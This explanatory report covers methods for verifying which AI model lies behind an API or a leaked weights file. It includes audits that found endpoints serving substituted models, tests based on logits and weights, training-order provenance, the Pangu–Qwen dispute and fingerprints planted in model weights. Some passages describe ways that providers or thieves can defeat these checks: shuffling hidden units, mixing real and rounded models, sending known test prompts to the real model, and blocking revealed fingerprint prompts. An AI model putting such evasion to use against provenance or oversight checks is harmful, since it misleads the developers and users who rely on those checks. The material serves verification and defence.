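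The distance of 4/9 is no evidence that the models differ. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six answers to the reference and three to the service, and 12 of them give that distance, so the p-value is 60%. Even if the reference had answered "teal" three times and the service "red" three times, the p-value would be 2/20, or 10%. With five answers from each and the same total disagreement, it would be 2/252, or 0.8%.

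With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test detected rounded weights and watermarked text with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected every swap among 13 models except within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. After the researchers trained one Llama model further with a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time.

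### What audits of commercial services found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one provider's connection to one model. All of them offered Llama models, so the researchers could use the weights Meta had published as a reference. They counted an endpoint as failing only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a commonly accepted 16-bit version. Eleven endpoints failed, including every one from Perplexity, while all of Together.ai's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai and says the researchers didn't share their results with any provider before publication.

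A provider can fail the test without swapping the model, for example by rounding the weights more heavily, adding instructions or handling a setting incorrectly. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

In October 2026, Parikh used the one-word questions to check 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter. Ninety-two matched the advertised model. The audit cost $7.20, including another eight endpoints that it couldn't score. Follow-up tests found quite different explanations for the four exceptions.

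| Claimed model | Closest match | Other evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B, in every run | It usually named itself Gemma 4, and its token counts on three messages were exactly Gemma 4's | Google's Gemma 4 under the wrong name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2, in every run | Other Kimi K2.5 endpoints also matched Kimi K2 with reasoning switched off | Probably the claimed model without reasoning |
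| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 in two runs, Mixtral 8x22B in one | The endpoint was Mistral's own, and the two Small models have the same tokeniser | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B in one run, Grok 4.5 in two | Token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokeniser plus a fixed addition of 79 tokens | Unresolved |

The provider of the supposed Maverick replied that it was running Meta's official version, but didn't address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter. The case against it was strong because it rested on both word choice and token counts, which are largely separate kinds of evidence. The DeepSeek result shows that a closest match can be weak evidence on its own, since the same endpoint resembled models from two different companies within a few days.

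Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers' versions of the same model, as an equality test does. This flagged 22 endpoints as different, but 18 of them still matched the claimed model in the identification test. Treating every statistical difference as a swap would therefore have led to many wrong accusations.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", proxy services that resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting how they get it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones on eight models each. Using LLMmap's method with an updated list of models, they found that 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version.

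Only four of the 11 mismatches pointed to another developer. At two of the services, the model advertised as GPT-5 looked like the small Chinese model GLM-4-9B. At the third, GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-Chat looked like Google's Gemma 2. The other seven pointed to a relative of the advertised model. Some of these would have been odd substitutions for a cheating service to make, such as one service's GPT-5-mini, which matched the larger GPT-5. The method may have confused close relatives in some of these cases.

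The researchers estimated the method's error rates on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of them honest. The method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 18.7% for equality testing. If the 3% rate held for the commercial services, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false positive on average, so false positives are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. The rate might be higher for pairs of models that the six endpoints didn't cover.

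A fingerprint match did not guarantee the same performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time.

A provider that expects a test can make it less reliable. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that answered some requests with the real model and others with a rounded copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the equality test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

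Someone offered a supposedly leaked model, such as the Oceanus access that a reseller allegedly sold in June 2026, could use these methods mainly to expose a fake. The buyer could put the same 40 questions to the reseller's model and to every Claude model already on sale. A very close match with an older model would suggest that the seller had relabelled it. If nothing matched closely, the model might be a new one from Anthropic, a new one from another developer, or an old one with long hidden instructions. Outputs posted by the seller are weaker evidence, because the seller chose them and may have edited them or produced them with any model.

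### What changes a model's answers

Hidden instructions lower accuracy, though often only modestly. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions, each twice, and identified the models 98% of the time when they had no hidden instructions. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." reduced accuracy to 89%, and telling the model that it was a friendly assistant called Ava reduced it to 86%. Asking each question four times raised these figures to 94% and 91%.

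These instructions were very short, and real ones can be much longer. On OpenRouter, a one-line question that counted as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o counted as 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7, so either xAI or OpenRouter was evidently adding a long text to every message. Equality tests are particularly unreliable when such text is added. Parikh cites a 2026 study, AgentProv, in which added instructions caused the test from *Model Equality Testing* to reject genuine models 67% of the time.

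How much further training affects recognition depends on how much it changes the model's answers. Pasquini and colleagues compared five modified versions of a Llama model with the original. A version changed to stop refusing harmful requests stayed closest to the original, since most of its other answers were much the same. A version trained on medical data moved furthest away and began to say that OpenAI had developed it.

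Tracing a modified model to its parent is much harder than recognising a known version. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five of 22 modified models and in the top three for 11. Someone who steals a model and trains it further may hide its origin from this kind of test without meaning to.

Answers can still sometimes reveal a relationship between two models. In Parikh's study, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, were each other's closest match. Bruckner had already found their answers about as similar as two halves of one model's answers. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5. It could have built the model from Qwen3's weights, but two models that learned from similar answers might also end up this close.

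Sun and colleagues showed how strong that effect can be by training base versions of Llama and Gemma, which have had no training as assistants, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling two such models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained two identical copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

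A model's style can therefore reflect the model whose answers it was trained on rather than who built it, which seriously weakens "it sounds like Claude" as evidence of an anonymous model's origin. A tokeniser match would help separate the two explanations, since training on another model's text doesn't change the tokeniser.

### Models missing from the reference set

A classifier with a fixed list of models has to choose one of them, and an unreleased model normally isn't on the list, because outsiders have no verified answers from it. Most published accuracy figures are for an easier task, in which the model is on the list.

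Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise models A, B and C, and an unfamiliar model answers ten questions. On average, A would give each answer 20% of the time, B 10% and C 5%. If the answers are independent, the probability of all ten is 0.2¹⁰ for A, or about one in ten million, 0.1¹⁰ for B and 0.05¹⁰ for C. A's probability is 99.9% of the total for the three models, so the classifier reports A with near certainty.

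But suppose the real A usually gives answers to which it assigns a probability of 60%. Ten typical answers from A would have a probability of 0.6¹⁰, about 59,000 times that of the ten the tester received. The unfamiliar model is a poor match for A and an even worse one for B and C. The classifier could identify A, B and C correctly almost every time and still mistake the unfamiliar model for A, because it only compares the candidates with one another.

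Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training set, then gave the classifier Grok's answers. It labelled 82.8% of them ChatGPT. Someone who didn't know that Grok was missing could easily have taken this as proof that OpenAI had made the model.

A better method would also detect when a model matches none of those on file. Pasquini and colleagues built a second classifier that uses a model's distance from all the fingerprints on file to classify it as new or known. It was right 82.3% of the time in a test on ten recent models. Parikh did not test any way of rejecting unknown models, and warns that the one-word method assigns them to the most closely related known model.

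Even at 82% accuracy, the detector's "known" results are unreliable when most of the models are new. Suppose that 90 of 100 anonymous models are unreleased, and that the detector is right 82% of the time for both new and known models. It would correctly flag about 74 of the new models but pass the other 16 as known, along with about eight of the ten known models. Of the 24 models it passed, 16 would therefore be new, and the classifier would misname all 16.

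Image generators present the same problem. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports 95.8% accuracy on 17 known generators. Low classifier confidence often indicated that an image came from one of ten generators outside that set. This signal was least useful for modified versions of a known generator, because the classifier confidently attributed their images to a related generator. New language models are also frequently modified versions of older ones.

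The nearest relative can still be a good lead. Ox Alpha most resembled GLM-5.3 and turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, from the same company, but Grok's resemblance to ChatGPT would have led to the wrong company. A tester can't tell from the match alone whether it points to the right company, and tests on familiar models may make a method look better than it is. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a token-count test that worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On models kept aside until the end, it reached a judgement in only half the cases, and in those it recognised half of the true family relationships.

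Researchers can quickly add a new model to a recognition method once they have a genuine sample of its answers. Pasquini and colleagues left each of their 42 models out of training in turn, then added its fingerprint to the list, and LLMmap recognised it 81.2% of the time. An evaluator or partner with authorised access to an unreleased model could supply such a fingerprint, although confidentiality terms might forbid it. Everyone else has to wait for the model's release and compare its answers with those saved earlier. By then the developer may have trained the model further, so an equality test could report a difference even if the earlier answers came from a leaked checkpoint of it.

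## Mathematical tests on token probabilities and weights

An API may return token probabilities along with a model's text, and anyone with a leaked model file has all the weights. Testers can use these numbers for stricter tests than comparing wording. For a few of these tests, researchers can calculate exactly how often an unrelated model would pass by chance.

### The space a model's outputs can occupy

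Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The last layer multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It computes a token's logit by multiplying each number in that token's row by the corresponding number in h and adding the results.

The vocabulary is usually far larger than the hidden state. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the 8,192 numbers in h determine the logits for all 128,256 tokens. Most combinations of logits can therefore never occur. W determines which ones can, and it differs between models.

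Suppose model A has three tokens and h is a single number. If A's W is (2, 1, 0), its logits are 2h, h and 0, so the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's always equals the ratio of the second's to the third's. When h is 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and both ratios are 2.72. When h is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and both ratios are 1.65.

Model B has a W of (3, 1, 0). When h is 0.5, its probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, with ratios of 2.72 and 1.65. Model A could not have produced this output. The two models can give the same probabilities only when h is 0, which makes all three tokens equally likely.

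A tester can find such a rule without knowing W. If h contains d numbers, the logarithms of the probabilities (after subtracting their average) lie in a flat space with at most d dimensions. About d varied outputs are enough to map that space, and every later output from the same model must be a weighted sum of those already collected. An output that doesn't fit came from another model or was altered on the way. The mapping also reveals d, which developers often keep secret.

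*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) recounts how researchers worked this out in 2024. A group led by Nicholas Carlini confirmed that the hidden state of OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536 numbers. Finlayson's group estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's has at most 4,650. This signature is easy to fake, because anyone who has mapped the space can adjust another model's outputs to lie inside it.

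### The ellipse

In 2025, Finlayson and his colleagues described a tighter limit on a model's outputs. Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so every hidden state lies on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse, or strictly an ellipsoid with as many dimensions as h has numbers.

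For example, suppose a model has three tokens and two numbers in h, and normalisation makes the squares of those two numbers add up to 1. The rows of W are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the logits are 3h₁, h₂ and 0. Let x be the logarithm of the first token's probability divided by the third's, and y the logarithm of the second's divided by the third's. Every output must satisfy

(x/3)² + y² = 1.

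If h is (0.6, 0.8), then x is 1.8 and y is 0.8, and the sum is 0.36 + 0.64, or 1. An output with x at 1.8 and y at 0.5 gives a sum of 0.61, so this model cannot have produced it. The flat-space test would be useless here, because two numbers in h are enough to produce any combination of three probabilities.

To test a real output, the tester reverses the last layer's calculation and checks whether the recovered hidden state has the right length. This takes little computation. The tester needs the weights of the last layer and the normalisation step, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. One token of output is enough if it includes probabilities for a large part of the vocabulary.

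Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' flat spaces, so that only the ellipse could be used to tell them apart. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

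Forging an output is much harder than checking one. A forger without the weights would first have to work out the ellipse from the model's answers, which takes about d(d + 3)/2 of them. The cost grows faster still, because an API that reveals only a few probabilities at a time requires many requests for each complete answer. These estimates use OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

| Model | Numbers in h | Answers needed | Cost of collecting them |
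|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | At most 4,650 (estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if it cost as much as GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger would then have to fit an ellipse to the answers. The computing time grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d multiplies it by 64. Extrapolating from much smaller cases, the researchers estimated that the fitting would take thousands of years on their 64 processors for a typical model with 70 billion weights. They warned against taking that figure literally and could not rule out an undiscovered shortcut.

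They also proposed using the test in disputes. A developer could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could judge whether a harmful answer came from the developer's model. A cheat might string together many saved genuine outputs into a conversation that never happened, and each output would pass the check. To catch this, the third party would also have to test whether each output fits the text before it, or search a record of everything the model had produced.

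The main obstacle to tracing leaks with this test is that it needs token probabilities, which a screenshot doesn't contain. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a few models and through workarounds. Estimating the probabilities by asking the same question many times would be far too crude, since most tokens in the vocabulary would never appear.

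Changing the last layer or altering the probabilities also removes the signature, so further training before release can defeat both this test and an equality test. The developer is better placed because it can compare the outputs with every checkpoint it has kept.

### Comparing weights with shuffled copies

Anyone with a leaked file can compare its weights with those of a known model. But a similarity score means little unless they also know how similar two unrelated models would be. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get that baseline from the two models themselves.

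Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own set of weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Training starts from random weights drawn the same way for every position, and the usual training methods also treat all positions alike. A training run that produced the units in the order 1, 2, 3 was therefore just as likely to produce them in the order 3, 1, 2.

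A tester can measure how similar a suspect model is to a known model, then shuffle the known model's units 99 times and measure the similarity each time. If the suspect model was trained independently, the real order has no advantage over the shuffled ones. The 100 scores are then exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The real order would score highest only 1% of the time, so when it does, the p-value is 0.01. More shuffles allow a lower p-value, down to 0.001 with 999.

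Further training normally leaves a model's units in their original positions. For example, a known model might have three units with one weight each, 5, 1 and 3, which further training changes to 5.1, 0.9 and 3.2. The total difference between the two models is 0.4 with the units in their original order and at least 4.0 in each of the other five orders. With only three units, the original order would give the smallest difference by chance one time in six, but real layers have far too many possible orders for that to be a problem.

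The argument makes no assumption about the training data or how the suspect model was trained, but it does require that the known model's training treated all units alike. Some older methods, which switch off random units during training, need a slightly more general version of the proof.

Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test that can reach much lower p-values. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures whether paired units tend to be in the same position. The behavior of this measure under random pairing is already known, so the test doesn't need shuffled copies. The researchers then combined the results from all the layers.

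They tested 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. In 69 of these pairs the models were related, and the tests identified all 69. The results for Llama 2 7B include these:

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from pairing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original LLaMA 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
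| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is a difficult case because it had 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 2 itself. Comparing the models' next-token probabilities worked less well, because it showed Llama 2 as closer to the original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, than to its descendant Code Llama.

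The test also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same design but separate starting weights, had an unremarkable result of 0.57.

A p-value of 0.01 means that unrelated models would give a result at least this extreme 1% of the time, not that there is a 1% chance the two models are unrelated. A tester who applied a cutoff of 0.01 to all 141 unrelated pairs in the study should expect one or two false matches. Someone who scans thousands of public models for relatives of a leaked file needs a much lower cutoff.

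### Disguised and altered files

A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling a stolen model's hidden units, which takes almost no effort and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses two sets of weights belonging to the same units. It pairs one model's units with the other's, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree.

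This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed almost exactly as true p-values would be. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced any one of Vicuna's 32 blocks of hidden units with a new block trained from scratch. It also works on models with different designs. For example, it identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

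As a control, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests on the pair at each of four points in training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not surprising among that many results. The tests found no clear evidence that the models were related, despite their nearly identical training, because "independent" here means only that the starting weights were independent.

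Several successors appeared in 2026. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) correctly classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, taking under 30 seconds per pair on one ordinary graphics card. The score in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) separated a model's true descendants from models trained only to imitate its answers, and it did not change when the researchers disguised a model's file without altering its answers. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al.) found that a model's random starting weights leave a mark that lasts throughout training.

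The weights in leaked files are often rounded to save space, as Miqu's were. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples weights from matching positions in two files and compares them. The tool read 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte rounded copy of Mistral 7B and scored its similarity to the original at 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. At that level of rounding, however, the tool cannot distinguish a rounded copy from a lightly retrained model.

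The tool can also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. The user has to supply the candidate source models, and leaving one out can produce misleading estimates.

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, so theirs returns no verdict when the evidence is weak. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families, though with a sample that size the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models with documented ancestry. However, it found no match for SOLAR 10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so a thief who changes the number of layers could escape detection.

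### The order of the training data

A developer can also look for traces of its own training run in a model whose weights it cannot see. Language models tend to predict recent training examples better than early ones. If the developer shuffled its data before training, a copy of its model should show this pattern, while an unrelated model should not.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. The developer takes a sample of its training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the correlation between those probabilities and the examples' order in training. As in the shuffled-weights test, the p-value is exact because, if the models are unrelated, the real order is only one of many equally likely orders.

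The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of examples. With a correlation r and n examples, the test statistic is

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)).

If r is 0.01, then 10,000 examples give a t of about 1, and chance alone would produce a value that high about 16% of the time. A million examples give a t of 10 and a p-value of around 10⁻²³. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, so the developer can reduce the number of examples needed by about nine-tenths by also measuring how well an unrelated model predicts each one.

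The researchers tried the test on more than 40 models that others had made by retraining Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose makers published the training data in the order it was used. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The evidence was weakest for three of the Pythia models, all of which had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than the model they came from. The test also worked, with more effort, when the suspect model returned only tokens, without their probabilities.

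The test also found an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. The documentation says that the model's makers removed duplicates from the training data, but the model's memory matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested methods that need only text, such as posts from a social media account that may be using somebody's model. One method counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other repeats the last part of the model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. On 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B, this second method gave a median p-value of 0.0014, although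 the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials. In small experiments, the second method stopped working once somebody had trained the model further on about 1% as much data as the original training used.

Only someone who has the training data and knows the order in which it was used can run these tests. For a closed model, that means the developer. A journalist offered access to a supposed Anthropic model could not use them, but Anthropic could test a reseller's service without giving its checkpoint to anyone. The researchers suggest that a developer could let outsiders verify a result by disclosing the order of only some of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

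A positive result identifies the training run but not which product uses the resulting model. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, so both would presumably match the same training data order, and Anthropic would need other evidence to tell which one a reseller was offering.

### Pangu and Qwen, 2025

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Such a model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model that anyone could download. Upcycling is one way to build a mixture-of-experts model from an ordinary one. The developer copies the ordinary model's blocks several times to make the experts, then trains the result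 further.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), relied on a simple statistic, the standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of weights is spread. Each layer's attention mechanism has four tables of weights, known as Q, K, V and O. The group calculated the standard deviation of each table in every layer, which gave four curves for each model showing how the spread changed from the first layer to the last. They then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves.

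The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the study had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also examined models with known parents and found that their curves stayed close to their parents' curves. One of these was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had made by upcycling a smaller Qwen model.

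Huawei denied the allegation on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to The Decoder, Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, and HonestAGI's analysis had since disappeared from GitHub.

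The other evidence was of uneven quality. Zhang (2025) reported that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", which shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code. Huawei more or less acknowledged this in a statement that the model referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as reported in Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. However, a company can reuse the program that runs a model without reusing any weights. A former employee also alleged that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to a news item summarised in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

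HonestAGI's statistic is weak mainly because it reduces millions of weights to one number, which would stay the same if all the weights inside a table were shuffled. Two models whose weights both become more spread out in deeper layers will have correlated curves even if they share nothing else. The group calculated p-values for its correlations, but the standard calculation treats each layer as a separate observation. Neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so these p-values, unlike the shuffled-copies test, can't reliably show how often unrelated models would score 0.927.

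Critics therefore focused on whether unrelated models could score as high. HonestAGI conceded on its project page, *LLM Fingerprint*, that some models may overlap in the V and O tables, the two with the highest correlations for Pangu. But it argued that Pangu matched Qwen in too many other places for coincidence, including the feed-forward tables, where the hidden units are. Those matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because a similar design and training method could produce several of them at once.

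Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later tested the statistic more systematically in *Who Built This Model?*, as part of a study of more than 110 pairs of models. They found that the scores of independently trained models overlapped substantially with those of different-sized models from the same series, even around 0.92. They had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may not be the same as a correlation of 0.92.

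Their results do not clear Huawei, because the statistic did give high scores to models that shared a base. The examples they list scored at least 0.999, well above Pangu's 0.927, but most of those models had received fairly light further training, while Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. Nobody knows what score to expect from an upcycled model after that much training.

Chen and colleagues proposed a better statistic, which uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each table. Weights usually average about zero, which makes this value proportional to the standard deviation, so much of the improvement probably comes from including the feed-forward tables as well as the attention tables. HonestAGI had also reported a close match in the feed-forward tables, so the new statistic might not have changed its conclusion.

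The correlation was a good reason to investigate but not proof that Pangu came from Qwen. Because Huawei released Pangu's weights, anyone can run a stronger test, the version of Zhu and colleagues' method that works on models with different designs. Alibaba could run another by checking whether Pangu shows traces of the order of Qwen's training data, though 13 trillion tokens of later training might have made them too faint to find.

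In September 2026 Huawei published the training code for a newer model, openPangu-2.0, as TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reported. This doesn't settle the argument over the 2025 model, because a company could run the same code starting from random weights or from somebody else's.

### Ancestry and authorship

Weight tests can show whether two models share ancestry, but not who made them. Miqu descends from Meta's Llama 2, but Mistral made it. If Huawei did build Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen, it would still be the model's maker, and its offence would be lying about the model's origin. If a leaked file shares ancestry with a public GLM model, it could come from Z.ai or from any company that downloaded GLM and trained it further.

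Most tests don't reveal which of two related models came first, because they give the same score in either order. The two might be parent and child, or both might descend from a third model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this by using another model from the same family. The method assumes that separate rounds of training usually move a parent's weights in different directions.

If models had only two weights, each could be plotted as a point on a plane, with the parent at (0, 0), one child at (3, 0) and another at (0, 4). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles. From the first child, reaching either the parent or the other child means moving back 3 units along the first axis, so the angle between those directions is only 53 degrees. The model from which the directions to the other two are closest to a right angle is therefore probably the parent.

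*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to reconstruct whole family trees of models, unlike tests that compare one pair at a time and don't show which model descends from the other. When only a model's next-token predictions are available, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) provides a list of likely ancestors instead of a single one. Its benchmark draws on 455 models that span up to three generations and have at most three billion weights each.

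Predictions and answers are a weaker guide to ancestry than weights, partly because a model can pick up another's habits by training on its answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that training a Llama-based model on the output of another model, with which it shared no weights, raised their similarity by 0.10. Answers can also fail to reveal real ancestry. *One Token Is Enough* found that one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

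Chen and colleagues estimate how far a model has changed from its base model by comparing the main directions in each weight matrix. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of a small instruction dataset, its similarity to the original was 0.976, and when they used the whole dataset, it was 0.889. Meta's own assistant version scored 0.814. An outsider with a leaked file could use this method to judge how heavily somebody had retrained a public model, but not to identify who had done it.

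To establish authorship, a tester needs evidence that only the maker could have left or provided. An exact match with a checkpoint the developer never released would be very strong evidence, because any copy must have come from the developer or someone it gave the file to. But as with Miqu, only someone who already has the checkpoint can make that comparison.

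## Marks that show which recipient leaked a copy

An exact match between a leaked file and an unreleased checkpoint would show that the file came from the checkpoint's developer, but not who leaked it. If 40 organisations received the checkpoint, they all have the same file, so the developer needs another way to tell them apart. When the model stays on a server, each recipient has its own account, and the server logs which account sent each request. When the developer hands over the weights, it can put a different mark in each copy.

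Logs are of little use once a recipient has the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that generally nobody can centrally monitor a model whose weights are public. The same is true of a private copy on a partner's machines.

### Account logs

A server's log may include each request's time, API key, source network address and sometimes its text. If a developer suspects that a proxy reseller is using a tester's account, it can buy access from the reseller, send a prompt containing a long random string, and search its own logs for that string. Nobody else is likely to have sent the same string, so a matching entry identifies the account behind the service. If there is no match, the reseller may be selling a different model.

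The developer can also search its records for an answer that somebody has posted online, if it still has the text. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, so a search for an answer posted two months after the model wrote it might find nothing.

A log entry identifies the account that made a request, but not the person using it. The Discord group that used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 got in through a contractor's access, and its requests could have looked the same as the contractor's. If ten employees share a login, any of them could have passed it to a reseller. Separate logins, which Google requires of its Fairwind partners, narrow the ten to one, but someone may have stolen that person's key. Requests arriving from another country while the employee is working at the office suggest a second user, but don't show whether the employee lent the key or lost it.

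### Planting a fingerprint

A developer can mark a model's weights by training the model further on secret prompts, each paired with a set reply. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it the same prompts. An unrelated model is unlikely to give the set replies, so a model that gives most of them is probably a copy or a descendant. The developer can choose different prompts and replies for each recipient, which can show whose copy leaked. Natural fingerprints, such as a model's habitual word choices, can't show this because they are the same in every copy.

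Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, tested an early version of this marking method on 11 models. They trained each model to answer ten secret prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The prompts combined classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The training data also included about 50 ordinary examples to keep the model from giving strange replies to everything. Marking a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

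The researchers then trained the marked models further, as a customer might. In their main result, every mark survived in all 11 models, but that version of the test requires the suspect model's weights. When they could only send prompts, 32% to 78% of the marks survived, depending on the model.

Writing the secret prompts as a conversation worked much better. Xu and colleagues tried this on four models, each retrained on three datasets. All the marks survived in 11 of the 12 cases, and three-quarters survived in the other. However, two of the retrained Llama 2 models also gave the set reply to prompts that merely resembled the secret ones (about 20% of such prompts in one case and 36% in the other), which would make the mark easier for others to discover.

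This method was meant to show who made a model, not which recipient leaked it. Anyone running a stolen copy can easily notice strings of unrelated characters. The developer also reveals a prompt each time it uses one to prove its case, and other people can then block that prompt, so a set of ten can run out quickly.

### Thousands of marks in one model

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 marks in Llama 3.1 8B with little effect on its benchmark scores. Their secret prompts were in natural English, so they are hard to tell from ordinary users' requests. Earlier methods paired such prompts with random replies. Performance fell noticeably beyond 256 marks because the model had to learn so many answers it would never normally give.

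The researchers instead chose replies that the model already gave, but rarely. They ranked the possible next tokens by probability and set aside the most likely ones until their combined probability reached at least 80%. They then picked one of the next three at random. For example, if the six most likely tokens had probabilities of 50%, 20%, 12%, 6%, 4% and 3%, they would set aside the first three and pick one of the other three. Before training, the chosen replies had an average probability of 1.4%.

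They also took precautions during training to keep the model close to the original. With 1,024 marks, the results were:

| Set replies | Precautions | Benchmark score | Marks that survived further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
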